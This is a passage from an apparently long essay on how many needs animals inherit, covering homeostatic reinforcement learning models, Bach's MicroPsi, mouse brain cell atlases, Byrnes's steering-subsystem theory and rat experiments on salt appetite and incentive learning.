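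The model's prediction errors agreed fairly well with dopamine release in five rats. The first five of ten squirts of salt water into the mouth released more dopamine than the last five, and the model's errors shrank in the same way. Sodium and lithium produced a signal in both the rats and the model, but potassium did not.

This was not a hard test, however. The researchers scaled the signals so that the model and the rats matched on one response, and found no statistically significant difference on the others. With so few animals, a fairly poor model might have passed. They also assumed that sodium and lithium start with the same taste value, so it is no surprise that the model treats them alike.

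For longer sessions, the model predicts that rats with a choice of sodium and lithium will come to value the taste at about half its true worth, because only about half their licks give them sodium. It predicts that rats with only lithium will eventually stop drinking it. Lithium also makes rats ill, which would complicate the experiment. Real rats run to a cue for salt the first time they are depleted of sodium. The simulated rats couldn't do this, because they store a value for each action and change it only with experience, but a version that recalculates the reward from the present state of the body could.

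These models all concern bodily needs. Keramati and Gutkin say that their theory covers only rewards tied to a regulated quantity, and that extending it to companionship and novelty "remains a key challenge". A modeller could invent a variable for companionship and give it a set point, but would have to explain what in the body the variable represents.

### Psi theory and MicroPsi

In Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory and Bach's MicroPsi, which grew out of it, company and information are needs, just as food is. Psi theory has five basic needs, according to *The Role of Motivation in Complex Problem Solving*. An existential need covers thirst, hunger and the avoidance of pain. The others are sex, affiliation (belonging to a group), certainty (being able to predict what will happen) and competence (being able to cope with it).

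*Introduction to the MicroPsi Architecture* (Bach, 2016) sorts eight needs into three groups. The physiological needs are food, water and an intact body. The social needs are affiliation, which is satisfied by signs of acceptance and frustrated by signs of rejection, and legitimacy, which is the need to live up to norms the agent has made its own. The cognitive needs are competence, certainty and aesthetics, which includes a taste for certain landscapes and for elegant representations. In *Functional Modeling of Personality Properties Based on Motivational Traits*, Bach acknowledged that the list of social needs was incomplete and left out sex.

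Certainty is one of the eight needs in Bach's MicroPsi model. An agent satisfies it when its expectations come true, even unpleasant ones, and when it can predict far ahead without the future branching into many possibilities. A dark room would satisfy this need very well, but a MicroPsi agent would still leave because the room would not meet its needs for food and company. Bach's model therefore treats reducing uncertainty as one motive among several, with a weight that the designer can change, whereas Friston derives all the motives from it.

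The gap between a need's target and its current value produces an urge. When the gap shrinks, a pleasure signal links the urge to the agent's current situation, and then to the remembered steps that led up to it. The next time the urge arises, the agent can use those steps as a plan. Needs differ in weight, in how strongly success and failure register, and in how fast satisfaction fades.

Several urges are usually active at once. To choose between them, the agent considers how strong each urge is, whether its surroundings offer an opportunity, and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose its urge for water is 0.6 with a 30% chance of finding any, and its urge for food is 0.5 with a 90% chance. If it multiplies the two numbers, water scores 0.18 and food 0.45, so it goes to look for food. (Bach speaks only of heuristics here, so multiplication is just one way to do it.)

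A rival urge must also exceed a threshold before it can replace the current goal. Without the threshold, an agent between a bush and a stream might eat one berry, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, walk to the stream for one sip, and turn back.

In his slides from seven years before the Fridman interview, Bach states as a premise that every goal serves a hard-wired need, without giving evidence for it.

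Researchers have turned these theories into working programs. *PSI* (2013) presents Dörner's theory as a formal architecture, and a student thesis, *Towards motivated agents*, put MicroPsi's motivation system into an agent in the game Minecraft. In one study, 20 people and 20 Psi programs each spent two hours steering a robot around a simulated island, where it needed fuel and water and had to collect nuggets. The average person and the average program behaved similarly on eight measures, but averages can match even if no single program behaves like any single person. The study also doesn't show which needs were responsible for the similarity. Finding out would require removing the needs one at a time and seeing what changes.

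Bach's account of personality is so far mostly a specification. An agent counts as neurotic if it reacts badly to failure and its levels of competence and certainty fall quickly, and as an extravert if its level of affiliation falls quickly. But Bach chose these settings to fit the descriptions of the traits, and in 2012 the model ran only in simple simulations of several agents. A later version displayed the changing urges of actors in video clips, but people first had to label what was happening to them.

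### Why evolution would install needs

Dörner and Bach chose the needs in their models by hand, but animals' needs evolved without a designer. Belikov (2026) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that nature doesn't give organisms a reward function, so evolution must have produced preferences of some kind. Animals don't just inherit a single reward for reproducing, which may seem odd, since natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants.

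A learner could learn very little from such a reward, because by the time a litter arrives, a rat has done thousands of things that might have contributed to it and cannot tell which ones mattered. Discounting makes this worse. If a rat discounts by 1% an hour, a litter 60 days away is worth about half a millionth of a litter now, while the reward from a drink of water comes within seconds.

A reward for staying alive would have a similar problem, because an animal that dies of thirst learns nothing from it. MicroPsi's needs don't include survival, which Bach regards as an abstract concept that the other needs serve. Keramati and Gutkin show how a graded drive avoids the problem. They started agents 30 units from the set point, without any knowledge of which actions were good, and let them move one unit at a time. In a million trials, one agent never went more than 40 units away. Among 100,000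 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61. Each step in the wrong direction brought a small penalty, so the agents turned back long before they reached a dangerous state. It helped that they could undo any step, which an animal that walks off a cliff can't do.

*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1991) simulated creatures whose built-in rewards evolved. The creatures lived among plants, predators and obstacles, and each inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated the creature's situation and stayed the same for life. The action network controlled the creature's behaviour, and the creature trained it during its life to reach situations that the evaluation network rated highly. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced and the others died out, without anyone scoring them. Populations that could both evolve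 and learn lasted longer than populations that could do only one. Over many generations, some behaviour that the creatures at first had to learn became inborn.

To find which rewards work best, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the same learning program many different reward functions and measured the fitness of the resulting agents. In one small grid world, fitness depended only on eating, but an agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and the food and water were in different places. The best reward functions took account of thirst as well as hunger. In another world, food came in boxes, but the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward functions there made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the agent had already learned to open them when the food appeared. In both worlds, agents with the best reward functions were fitter than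 agents whose only reward was the fitness score.

An agent with unlimited time and foresight could work out that water leads to food, so it would gain nothing from the extra reward, but animals don't have unlimited time. The experiment supports part of what Bach believes, because a limited agent learned better from several nearby rewards than from one distant reward. It doesn't test whether prediction alone would be enough, because all the agents had some reward.

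Rewards of this kind can also go wrong when conditions change. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by giving its reward a bonus that doesn't depend on need. If drive is the squared distance between the animal's energy level and its set point, a bonus of 200 on food worth 20 units of energy has the same effect as raising the set point by 5 units, and the simulated animal keeps overeating. A reward for reproducing wouldn't have this fault, but it would be nearly useless for learning what to eat. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that a stable body is itself only a means to reproduction, and that some parents sacrifice themselves for their young.

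### Simulated animals with two needs

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated four-legged animal trained with homeostatic rewards. It lived in a walled field with ten red and ten blue food balls, each colour supplying a different imaginary nutrient. It sensed its posture, the nearest food in each direction and its two nutrient levels, and controlled eight joints 20 times a second. Its reward was the decrease in squared distance between its nutrient levels and their set points, minus penalties for tilting over and using force, so the reward was not purely homeostatic. Over up to 150 million training steps, or about 87 days of simulated time, it learned to walk and find food. When its metabolism kept the nutrients separate, it also learned to choose the colour that supplied the nutrient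 it was short of.

The researchers then gave the simulated animals food that contained both nutrients in a fixed proportion, so that they couldn't get enough of one without eating too much of the other. Biologists have found that some animals in this situation stop eating at the point closest to their ideal intake of both nutrients, some stop when their excess of one equals their shortfall of the other, and some regulate one nutrient and ignore the other. The simulated animals showed all of these patterns, which earlier work had found in locusts, but the analysis included only the simulated animals that survived each test.

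The reward function was the same every time, and the patterns came from differences in metabolism. Animals that balanced an excess against a shortage had bodies that could turn a surplus of one nutrient into the other. Animals that ignored a nutrient had bodies in which its level never changed. Yoshida and colleagues also came close to this last pattern without changing the metabolism, by increasing the weight of the blue nutrient in the reward up to 16 times that of the red. As the weight increased, the animals paid less and less attention to red.

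An animal might therefore ignore a nutrient because its body never runs short of it, or because the shortage hardly affects its reward. A record of what it ate wouldn't show which explanation is right. Simulations of this kind can show that a few needs are enough to produce a behaviour, given a suitable body and a lot of practice, but finding out whether locusts have the same needs requires studying locusts.

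Real insects differ from the model in how they learn about nutrients. In an experiment that Yoshida and colleagues describe, insects learned to associate a smell with food that contained protein, but not with food that contained carbohydrate. A reward based only on distance from a set point does not explain this difference. The insects may have inherited separate learning rules for each nutrient. If so, an account of their needs would have to include those rules as well as the set points.

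## Anatomy: how many needs are wired in, and what the genome can specify

If insects inherit a separate learning rule for each nutrient, the full list of what an animal inherits could be long. Bach estimated that there are hundreds of physiological needs, probably dozens of social ones and a few cognitive ones. Biologists can't count needs just by looking at a brain, but they can now count its types of cell, and they find the most types in deep regions that help to manage eating, drinking, breathing and mating. Some neuroscientists think this is because many separate drives evolved there.

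### Counting the kinds of cell

The cells in a brain carry nearly the same genes but use different ones, so biologists can sort them into kinds by measuring which genes are active. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) measured about 7 million mouse brain cells, discarded the poor-quality readings, and sorted the remaining 4 million or so into 5,322 clusters, 98% of them neuronal. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) used cell nuclei and a different sorting method, and found 4,998 clusters.

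Neuroscientists had often expected the cortex, the outer layer that does much of the work of perception and planning, to be among the most varied parts. Yao and colleagues' main groups of neurons show otherwise:

| Group of neurons | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and nearby areas | 1,051 |
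| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its neighbour, the epithalamus | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

(Some clusters belong to two groups, so the numbers add up to more than the total.) Size doesn't explain the pattern. The cortex and the structures that develop with it have 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major parts of the brain and supplied far more of the cells, yet they had only a middling number of clusters. Langlieb and colleagues used a different measure of variety, the number of kinds of cell needed to account for 95% of the mapped positions in a region. The midbrain had the highest number, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the two lower parts of the brainstem.

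Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who both worked on the second atlas, offered an explanation in a preprint in February 2026. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, propose that the number of kinds of cell, T, follows a power law in the number of neurons, N:

T = c × Nᵏ

where c is a constant. They put the exponent k below 1 in the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and above 1 in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, a group of structures deep in the forebrain. To take round numbers for illustration, if k is 0.25, a region with ten times as many neurons has 1.8 times as many kinds. If k is 1.25, it has nearly 18 times as many. An exponent above 1 also means that larger regions have fewer cells of each kind. That can't continue indefinitely, so the law can hold only over a limited range of sizes.

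Chen and Macosko propose that the cortex grew by copying a general-purpose learning circuit, which can handle faces in one place and music in another because it receives different inputs. The hypothalamus and brainstem grew by adding specialised circuits, as tax software grows by adding rules. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in a precisely timed sequence, and the circuit has to monitor breathing and the contents of the mouth and stomach. They think there are hundreds of inborn behaviour patterns like this.

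They also describe these regions as the animal's reward function. A chess program can use a very simple one, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They argue that an animal needs one with many components, because it can fail in many more ways and has only one life. As evidence, they cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, air hunger, itch or nausea.

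### Why a kind of cell is not a need

The retina also has dozens of distinct kinds of neuron, including one that responds to upward motion, but they don't each correspond to a separate need. Part of the brainstem's variety probably has a similar explanation, because its neurons move the eyes and time the breath, among other things, and these tasks require specialised wiring whether or not the animal wants anything.

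A single bodily signal can also reach many kinds of cell, so counting the cell populations that respond to it would overstate the number of needs. According to Chen and Macosko, hundreds of cell populations in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum carry the receptor for GLP-1, the gut hormone that several weight-loss drugs mimic.

The cell counts therefore set only a very loose limit on the number of needs. In the table, the three groups that include the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have roughly 3,900 clusters between them. If every cluster served exactly one need, there would be room for about 390 needs at ten clusters each, which would fit Bach's view, or about 39 at a hundred each.

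The clusters are also less certain than the totals make them seem. In *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain*, French, Suresh and Gillis (2025) compared the two atlases, each with more than 5,000 clusters, and found 2,009 pairs in which each cluster was the other's best match. Cells in the cerebellum were especially likely to belong to a matched pair, and those in the hypothalamus especially unlikely. The hypothalamus, which matters most for hunger and thirst, is therefore one of the regions where biologists agree least about which kinds of cell exist, probably because it has so many similar kinds.

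The atlases agree much better on which regions have many clusters and which have few (rank correlation 0.91), even though they sampled the regions differently. *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain* also reports more than 5,000 clusters, but it adds little independent support for that number because its sequenced cells, about 4 million, were apparently the same ones that Yao and colleagues had sorted.

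Researchers also disagree about what the pattern means. Chen and Macosko describe the cells of the hypothalamus and brainstem as highly discrete, but Yao and colleagues found that clusters in these regions resemble each other more closely than clusters in the cortex do, and that many small nuclei there contain fewer kinds of cells than a single area of cortex. The variety comes from the many nuclei, each with different cells. Yao and colleagues also suggest that these cells handle survival and have changed little during evolution, whereas Chen and Macosko think evolution keeps adding new kinds. Either history is compatible with many inherited needs, but only the second explains the variety by a growing number of needs.

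Chen and Macosko's interpretation of the anatomy is a hypothesis in a review article, and it isn't independent of the theory it supports. They thank Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by whether they have to learn before they are useful. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. Its connections start out more or less random, so its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and the genome wires most of it. It runs reflexes that have to work from birth, and it sends the learning subsystem rewards and other teaching signals.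 An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses this division to explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other, although both have much the same learning machinery.

The boundary isn't sharp, because the steering subsystem also changes during life, for instance at puberty, or when an animal gains weight or wins fights. Chen and Macosko compare such changes to updating a variable in a program, since they alter the strength of a drive without creating a new one. The cell atlases also don't fully support Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because two patches of cortex with the same kinds of cell could still have different inborn connections.

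The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, or about 6.2 billion bits in all. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and naming one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore be more than half a million times too long for the genome, so most connections must come from general rules and from learning. But a list of five hundred needs, at a thousand bits each, would take up less than a ten-thousandth of the genome. Genes don't store lists in this way, but the comparison suggests that the genome is large enough for Bach's hundreds of needs.

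Byrnes describes a different limit, on how the genome can link innate responses to things the brain learns to recognise. Suppose mice would survive better if they feared hawks. A mouse's visual cortex might learn to recognise hawks, but which neurons come to represent them depends on what that mouse has seen and on its random starting connections. The genome is fixed before any of this happens, so it can't specify a connection from those neurons to the escape circuit. It has to build a separate detector for some cue simple enough to specify in advance, and connect that detector to the escape circuit.

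This would explain why the brain processes the same senses twice. Vision goes to the visual cortex, which learns, and also to the superior colliculus, a mostly inborn structure in the midbrain. Taste goes to an area of cortex and to a nucleus in the medulla. Byrnes thinks that any brain with both inborn responses and a general learning system would need this duplication, though the neuroscientist David Linden has cited it as an example of clumsy design.

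### The mouse and the dark shape

Mice have an inborn response to something like a hawk. Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister described it in 2013 in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*. They put a laboratory mouse in an enclosure with a shelter and a screen overhead. When the mouse was in the open, a black disc appeared on the grey screen and grew from 2 to 20 degrees of the visual field in a quarter of a second. (A fist at arm's length covers about 10 degrees.) The disc stayed that size for another quarter of a second, and the sequence repeated ten times with half-second pauses.

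The mice either started running for the shelter within a second or froze for much longer. Nothing had ever attacked them from the air, so they could hardly have learned the response from experience with predators. How often they reacted depended strongly on the details of the display, and the same disc on a screen below them didn't have this effect. Byrnes's argument predicts this sort of crude cue. A cardboard disc would presumably set off the detector and a hawk perched quietly on a post would not, because the detector doesn't represent hawks.

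Where the mouse runs next depends on learning. Ruben Vale, Dominic Evans and Tiago Branco found in 2017 that mice run to where they remember the shelter being, without needing to see it. They learned the location in a single visit of less than 20 seconds, and mice with no shelter mostly froze. The thirsty rat in the valley likewise had an inherited reason to move and a learned place to go. The mouse's inherited response is also close to a reflex in the strict sense, so it is one of the better examples for Bach's choice of word.

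It is less clear that this reflex is a need. A mouse that has seen no hawks for a week doesn't build up an urge to flee or go looking for shadows to run from. One could say that the mouse needs safety and that the shadow signals a sudden loss of it. But then the shadow is one of many triggers for a single need, along with the smell of a fox and the pain of a bite, and counting reflexes would greatly overstate the number of needs.

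### If the genome can reach so little

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner started from almost the same premise but drew a more radical conclusion in his 2022 essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. He pointed out that engineers struggle to find where a trained neural network stores the concept of a tree. The genome would similarly have to locate the concept of death, in a brain that hasn't formed any concepts yet. Turner concluded that the genome can't make people afraid of death by wiring fear to the thought of it. The same would apply to many other things people care about and to many of their biases, so those must arise less directly.

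Turner and Quintin Pope tried to explain how in their *shard theory* of human values. They assume that the cortex starts out mostly random, that it learns by predicting its inputs, and that inborn circuits reward some fairly simple events. In their example, a baby tastes juice. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity led to the drink, such as reaching for a pouch in view. After some repetition, the baby tends to go after juice whenever it seems within reach. Turner and Pope call such a learned tendency a shard, and they think adult values are large collections of shards.

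On this view, people learn most of what they want from a limited set of crude rewards, so a long list of inborn social and cognitive needs seems unnecessary. The theory easily explains why people care about things no ancestor encountered, such as money or a football club. It can also explain the fear of death. People start with inborn reactions to pain, suffocation and sudden falls, then learn that these can be part of dying. Bach's own model is consistent with the theory on this point, since it does not list survival as a need.

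But Turner's argument, which limits what can trigger an inborn reward, hardly limits how many inborn rewards there are. Evolution could have wired in five simple detectors or five thousand. The fruit fly is some evidence against a very small number. According to Asterisk, it has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which respond to different combinations of the fly's internal state and outside cues. Each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the structure where the fly learns associations. If a fly has about 20 separate teaching signals, it would be surprising if a mammal had only a handful, although these signals needn't correspond one-to-one with needs.

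Byrnes agrees that the genome can't point to a learned concept. He proposes that the brain learns to connect concepts to inborn responses through circuits called *Thought Assessors*, located mostly in and around the striatum. Each assessor learns to predict one particular signal sent by the steering subsystem. It starts with inputs from many neurons in the learning subsystem. Inputs that help it predict the signal grow stronger, and the rest weaken. After enough experience, a thought can activate the assessor, and the steering subsystem can respond to the assessor's output without representing the thought.

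Laughter is one of his most developed examples. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers it when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when a parent tickles a baby. An assessor learns which situations come before laughter, beginning with tickling and peekaboo. As the child grows up and understands more, the assessor can detect the same mixture of threat and safety in an awkward conversation or a joke, so the reaction the genome specified for tickling can extend to these too.

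Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds to thousands of assessors, each with its own steering signal. This estimate is close to Bach's range but doesn't confirm it, because some of the signals are for things like goosebumps and crying, which nobody would call needs, and no one has counted the assessors in a real brain.

The theory also requires each assessor to have something suitable to predict. Suppose a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires. An assessor could have learned to connect admired colleagues with shame, but only if some simpler event had triggered the inborn shame response earlier in her life. Byrnes therefore has to name a basic trigger that a hypothalamus could detect for every social drive he counts as inborn. He has hypotheses about several of them, but according to a sympathetic essay in Asterisk, neither their biology nor their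 algorithms are fully worked out.

Songbirds provide better evidence that an inborn reward can depend on something learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then makes thousands of attempts to sing it. Some of its dopamine neurons respond differently depending on whether a note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it, and these error signals disappear when the bird sings to a potential mate. The genome can't contain the tutor's song, because songs differ between tutors, but it could determine where in the brain the bird stores the song and connect a comparison circuit to that place. This possibility weakens Turner's argument wherever the brain has a dedicated place for a kind of memory, but leaves it largely intact for a concept like death, which has no obvious place.

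### Lists of needs and the rules behind them

Psychologists listed human needs long before anyone could sort neurons by their genes. In 1908 William McDougall described instincts as inborn tendencies and looked for main ones that each had their own emotion, such as flight with fear and curiosity with wonder. Henry Murray and his colleagues at Harvard studied fifty college-age men with interviews, tests and life histories, and published a list of needs in 1938. Steven Reiss asked thousands of people what mattered to them and grouped the answers statistically. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the founders of self-determination theory, counted only psychological needs that people in every culture must satisfy to thrive.

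| List | What counts as an item | Number |
|---|---|---|
| McDougall | An inborn tendency, ideally with its own emotion | 7 main instincts and a few others in 1908, 18 in a later version |
| Murray | A recurring direction in someone's behaviour and fantasies | About a dozen bodily needs and two dozen or more psychological ones |
| Reiss | A group of goals that people rate alike | 16 |
| Self-determination theory | A psychological condition that everyone needs to thrive | 3: autonomy, competence and relatedness |

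Bach's MicroPsi, with its eight needs, falls between the last two.

These lists contradict each other less than they seem to, because their compilers were counting different things. Reiss's list includes eating but not drinking, probably because his method picks out how people differ, and hardly anyone stands out for how much they value water. The method misses any need that everyone has to the same degree, even one that evolution has built in deeply. Self-determination theory leaves out hunger and thirst by design, since it covers only psychological needs.

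Without a rule for what counts, such lists can grow indefinitely. In 1924 the sociologist Luther Lee Bernard published a survey of the instincts that several hundred writers had claimed to find in people or animals. He counted more than 5,000 different ones. Writers could posit an instinct for almost any common behaviour, and the instinct then seemed to explain the behaviour. Bernard thought that most of these instincts were habits people had picked up from their surroundings. His survey is a good reason to distrust an unsupported figure like Bach's "hundreds". Sun and Firestone make a similar complaint about theorists who posit a new prediction for everything people do.

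Cell biologists face the same difficulty, though they have much better data. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* sorts about 433,000 cells at five levels of detail, which give 4, 13, 52, 156 and 452 clusters. Only the threshold for splitting the cells changes between levels. Langlieb and colleagues stopped dividing their clusters when fewer than three genes distinguished the next two. This gave 4,998 clusters, and a stricter rule would have given fewer. The review *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* describes another whole-brain mouse atlas, which has 308 clusters.

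The number of mountains in a range depends in the same way on how deep a dip must be to separate two peaks, but the terrain is the same however people count them. Whether a mouse inherits an aversion to dehydration doesn't depend on whether someone classifies it as thirst, fluid balance or staying alive. So the fact that no two lists of needs agree doesn't refute the claim that needs are built in, and Bach can't support that claim by listing a large number of them.

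His three figures are not equally plausible. "Hundreds" of physiological needs is believable if it includes every quantity the body regulates and every protective reflex. It is much less believable if a need has to change the animal's behaviour, since the body corrects many of those quantities without any. "A few" cognitive needs fits the lists reasonably well, because most of them include something like curiosity or competence. "Dozens" of social needs has the least support. Murray's list could supply that many if read generously, but he based it on the behaviour of adults, who had had about twenty years to learn what they wanted. The circuits researchers have identified in the mouse hypothalamus, which deal with loneliness and mating, fall far short of dozens.

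The writers Bernard surveyed could not tell which of their 5,000 instincts were real, because they looked mainly at behaviour that people had already had time to learn. Yilmaz and Meister avoided this problem by showing the disc to mice that had never met a hawk. Every other entry on a list of needs would have to pass a similar test in animals that have had no chance to learn the behaviour.

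## Animal experiments on hunger, thirst and salt appetite

Experimenters can use laboratory rats to test whether salt appetite is inherited. The rats' food contains plenty of salt, so they normally never run short, and an experimenter can create a shortage that is new to them. If a shortage triggers an inherited appetite for strong salt water, the rats shouldn't have to taste the salt first to find out that they now like it.

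### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran the test on 12 rats. A thin tube in each rat's mouth let them squirt in liquids it would never have drunk by choice. When one metal lever came out of the wall with a tone, the rat then got a squirt of 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect.

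After at least 50 pairings of the salt lever with the squirt, the rats turned away when the lever appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached and nibbled the sugar lever. One night, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. When the salt lever first came out, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and gnawed it within a few seconds. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them.

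The rats treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one, so the drugs hadn't just made them restless or attracted to levers in general. Robinson and Berridge concede that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to see a piece of metal as attractive. Later that day, when the rats got the salt squirt again, they made the tongue movements that rats normally make to sweet tastes 40 times as often as on any previous day. Given a bottle of 3% salt solution overnight, they drank 20.67 ml, against 2.67 ml in their normal state. Five days after the test, with their sodium back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the salt lever, although they hadn't tasted the 9% solution in the meantime and so hadn't relearned that it was nasty.

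In the standard models of reward learning, the value of a cue is roughly a running average of what has followed it. Suppose a salt squirt is worth −10 to a rat, and each squirt moves the lever's value a tenth of the way towards that figure. After 50 squirts, the lever is worth almost −10. If salt then becomes worth +10, the rat in the model has to taste it seven more times before the lever's value rises above zero, but the real rats didn't have to taste it again at all.

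They must therefore have remembered something more specific than that the lever was bad. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the lever had come to predict the salty taste itself, and that the state of the body then determined whether that taste was worth having. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had earlier proposed a formula in which a positive number, κ, represents the state of the body. For changes such as growing hunger, they multiply the cue's learned value by κ. Multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative value positive, so for salt they add log κ instead. If the learned value is −1.3, κ has to exceed about 3.7 before the lever becomes attractive. Dayan and Berridge later acknowledged that this describes the change without explaining how the brain produces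 it.

*Reward Bases*, a model from 2024, comes closer to an explanation by storing a separate learned value for each type of reward and weighting these values by the state of the body. Suppose the salt lever has a salt value of 1 and a sugar value of 0, and the sugar lever has the reverse. Suppose also that sugar always has a weight of +1, while salt has a weight of −1 when the rat has enough salt and +1 when it is depleted. Depletion then changes the salt lever's weighted value from −1 to +1 and leaves the sugar lever's at +1, although the rat has learned nothing new about either lever. A rat in its first shortage can't have learned the new weight for salt, so the weight most likely comes from inherited wiring.

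Learning might still explain the result in a less obvious way. The rats' food was slightly salty, and they may occasionally have been very slightly short of sodium while growing up, so they could have learned that salt is good in a shortage. They would have had to generalise a lot from very little experience, but nobody has ruled it out.

A better reply in defense of prediction is that the rats had had normal sodium all their lives, so even an ordinary, revisable expectation of normal sodium would have been strong on the first day of a shortage. If they had also learned from the 50 squirts that this taste raises sodium, that expectation alone could have sent them to the lever. An experimenter could test this by keeping rats short of sodium for weeks to see whether the appetite faded as they got used to the shortage. The salt lever experiment is therefore strong evidence against the view that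 animals value only what has been good in the past, but weaker evidence against Friston's view.

### When rats have to taste first

Other experiments, however, seem to show that rats must learn from experience what to seek when they are thirsty. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine let hungry rats press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices, so that the rats had to rely on memory. Rats that knew sugar water would relieve their thirst should have favoured the lever, but these rats used the lever and the chain equally. Rats that had previously drunk the sugar water while thirsty did favour the lever. Psychologists call learning from this kind of experience *incentive learning*.

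The same thing happens when a single need changes in strength. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, taught very thirsty rats to press a lever for a sugary drink and then tested them when they were only slightly thirsty. The rats pressed less only if they had already tried the drink in that milder state. The review *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes similar results for hunger. Rats that learned to press for food while hungry keep pressing at first when full, and rats that learned while full don't press more at first when hungry.

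So rats seem to know without experience that salt is good when they lack salt, but not that sugar water is good when they are thirsty. Dickinson and Balleine explain that rats choose actions by remembering how good the outcome was, and a rat that has drunk sugar water only while hungry doesn't remember how good it is when thirsty. With a cue like the salt lever, the rat doesn't have to choose an action to get the outcome, so the state of its body can directly change the value of what the cue predicts. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports that food cues triggered less dopamine release once rats had eaten their fill, without any new pairings of cue and food.

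Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan suggested in 2005 that uncertainty explains why a rat needs to taste sugar water while thirsty. On their account, the rat's planning system can predict that sugar water should be good for thirst, but the prediction is uncertain because the state is new. The habit system's estimate doesn't take the change into account, so it stays more certain and controls what the rat does. One drink while thirsty removes the planning system's uncertainty. Dayan and Berridge add that predictions from a cue may be less uncertain because they don't depend on whether an action will work.

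Byrnes offers a third explanation, based on his division between a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. He thinks a change in the body can alter behaviour by two pathways. In the first, the brain has learned from experience how good an outcome is in a given state, so its estimate of overall value changes with the state. In the second, the brain predicts something more specific, such as "salt is about to reach the tongue", and inherited circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond differently to that prediction when the body lacks salt. The rats in both experiments had no relevant experience, so the first pathway was blocked. The second worked for the salt lever but not for the sugar water, and Byrnes thinks the main reason is delay. The salt squirt came as soon as the lever went back into the wall, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water had to walk to a dispenser, open a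 flap and start drinking. He thinks predictions of bodily events fade over even a few seconds and a few steps.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. Rats that had learned to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but on the same day they rarely opened the flap to get at the food. Their lever pressing still reflected the value food had when they were hungry, and only their flap opening reflected its current value. The smell of food at the flap might explain the difference, but a 1995 follow-up also found that incentive learning mattered more for actions further from the food.

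Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine in the evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set out to buy more watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he got close to the stalls, and gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

In 1983, Dickinson and a colleague tested how salt shortage affects lever pressing in rats. One group had earned salt water by pressing and got plain water for free, while the other had earned plain water and got salt water for free. When deprived of salt, both groups pressed equally often, but rats that had tasted more salt water in the cage pressed more. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself reminded them of salt and made them eager to do something, and pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do. That seems right, because if the rats had been pressing to get salt, the group that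 had earned salt water should have pressed more.

How an animal generalises also matters, so delay is probably not the full explanation. When the sugar water was more dilute, thirsty rats favoured the lever straight away, perhaps because it tasted like ordinary water, which they had drunk plenty of when thirsty. Even so, the experiments suggest that an inherited need can by itself change the value of something the animal expects to get almost at once, but that for a goal several steps away, the animal often has to learn how good the outcome is in its present state.

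### Switching hunger and thirst on

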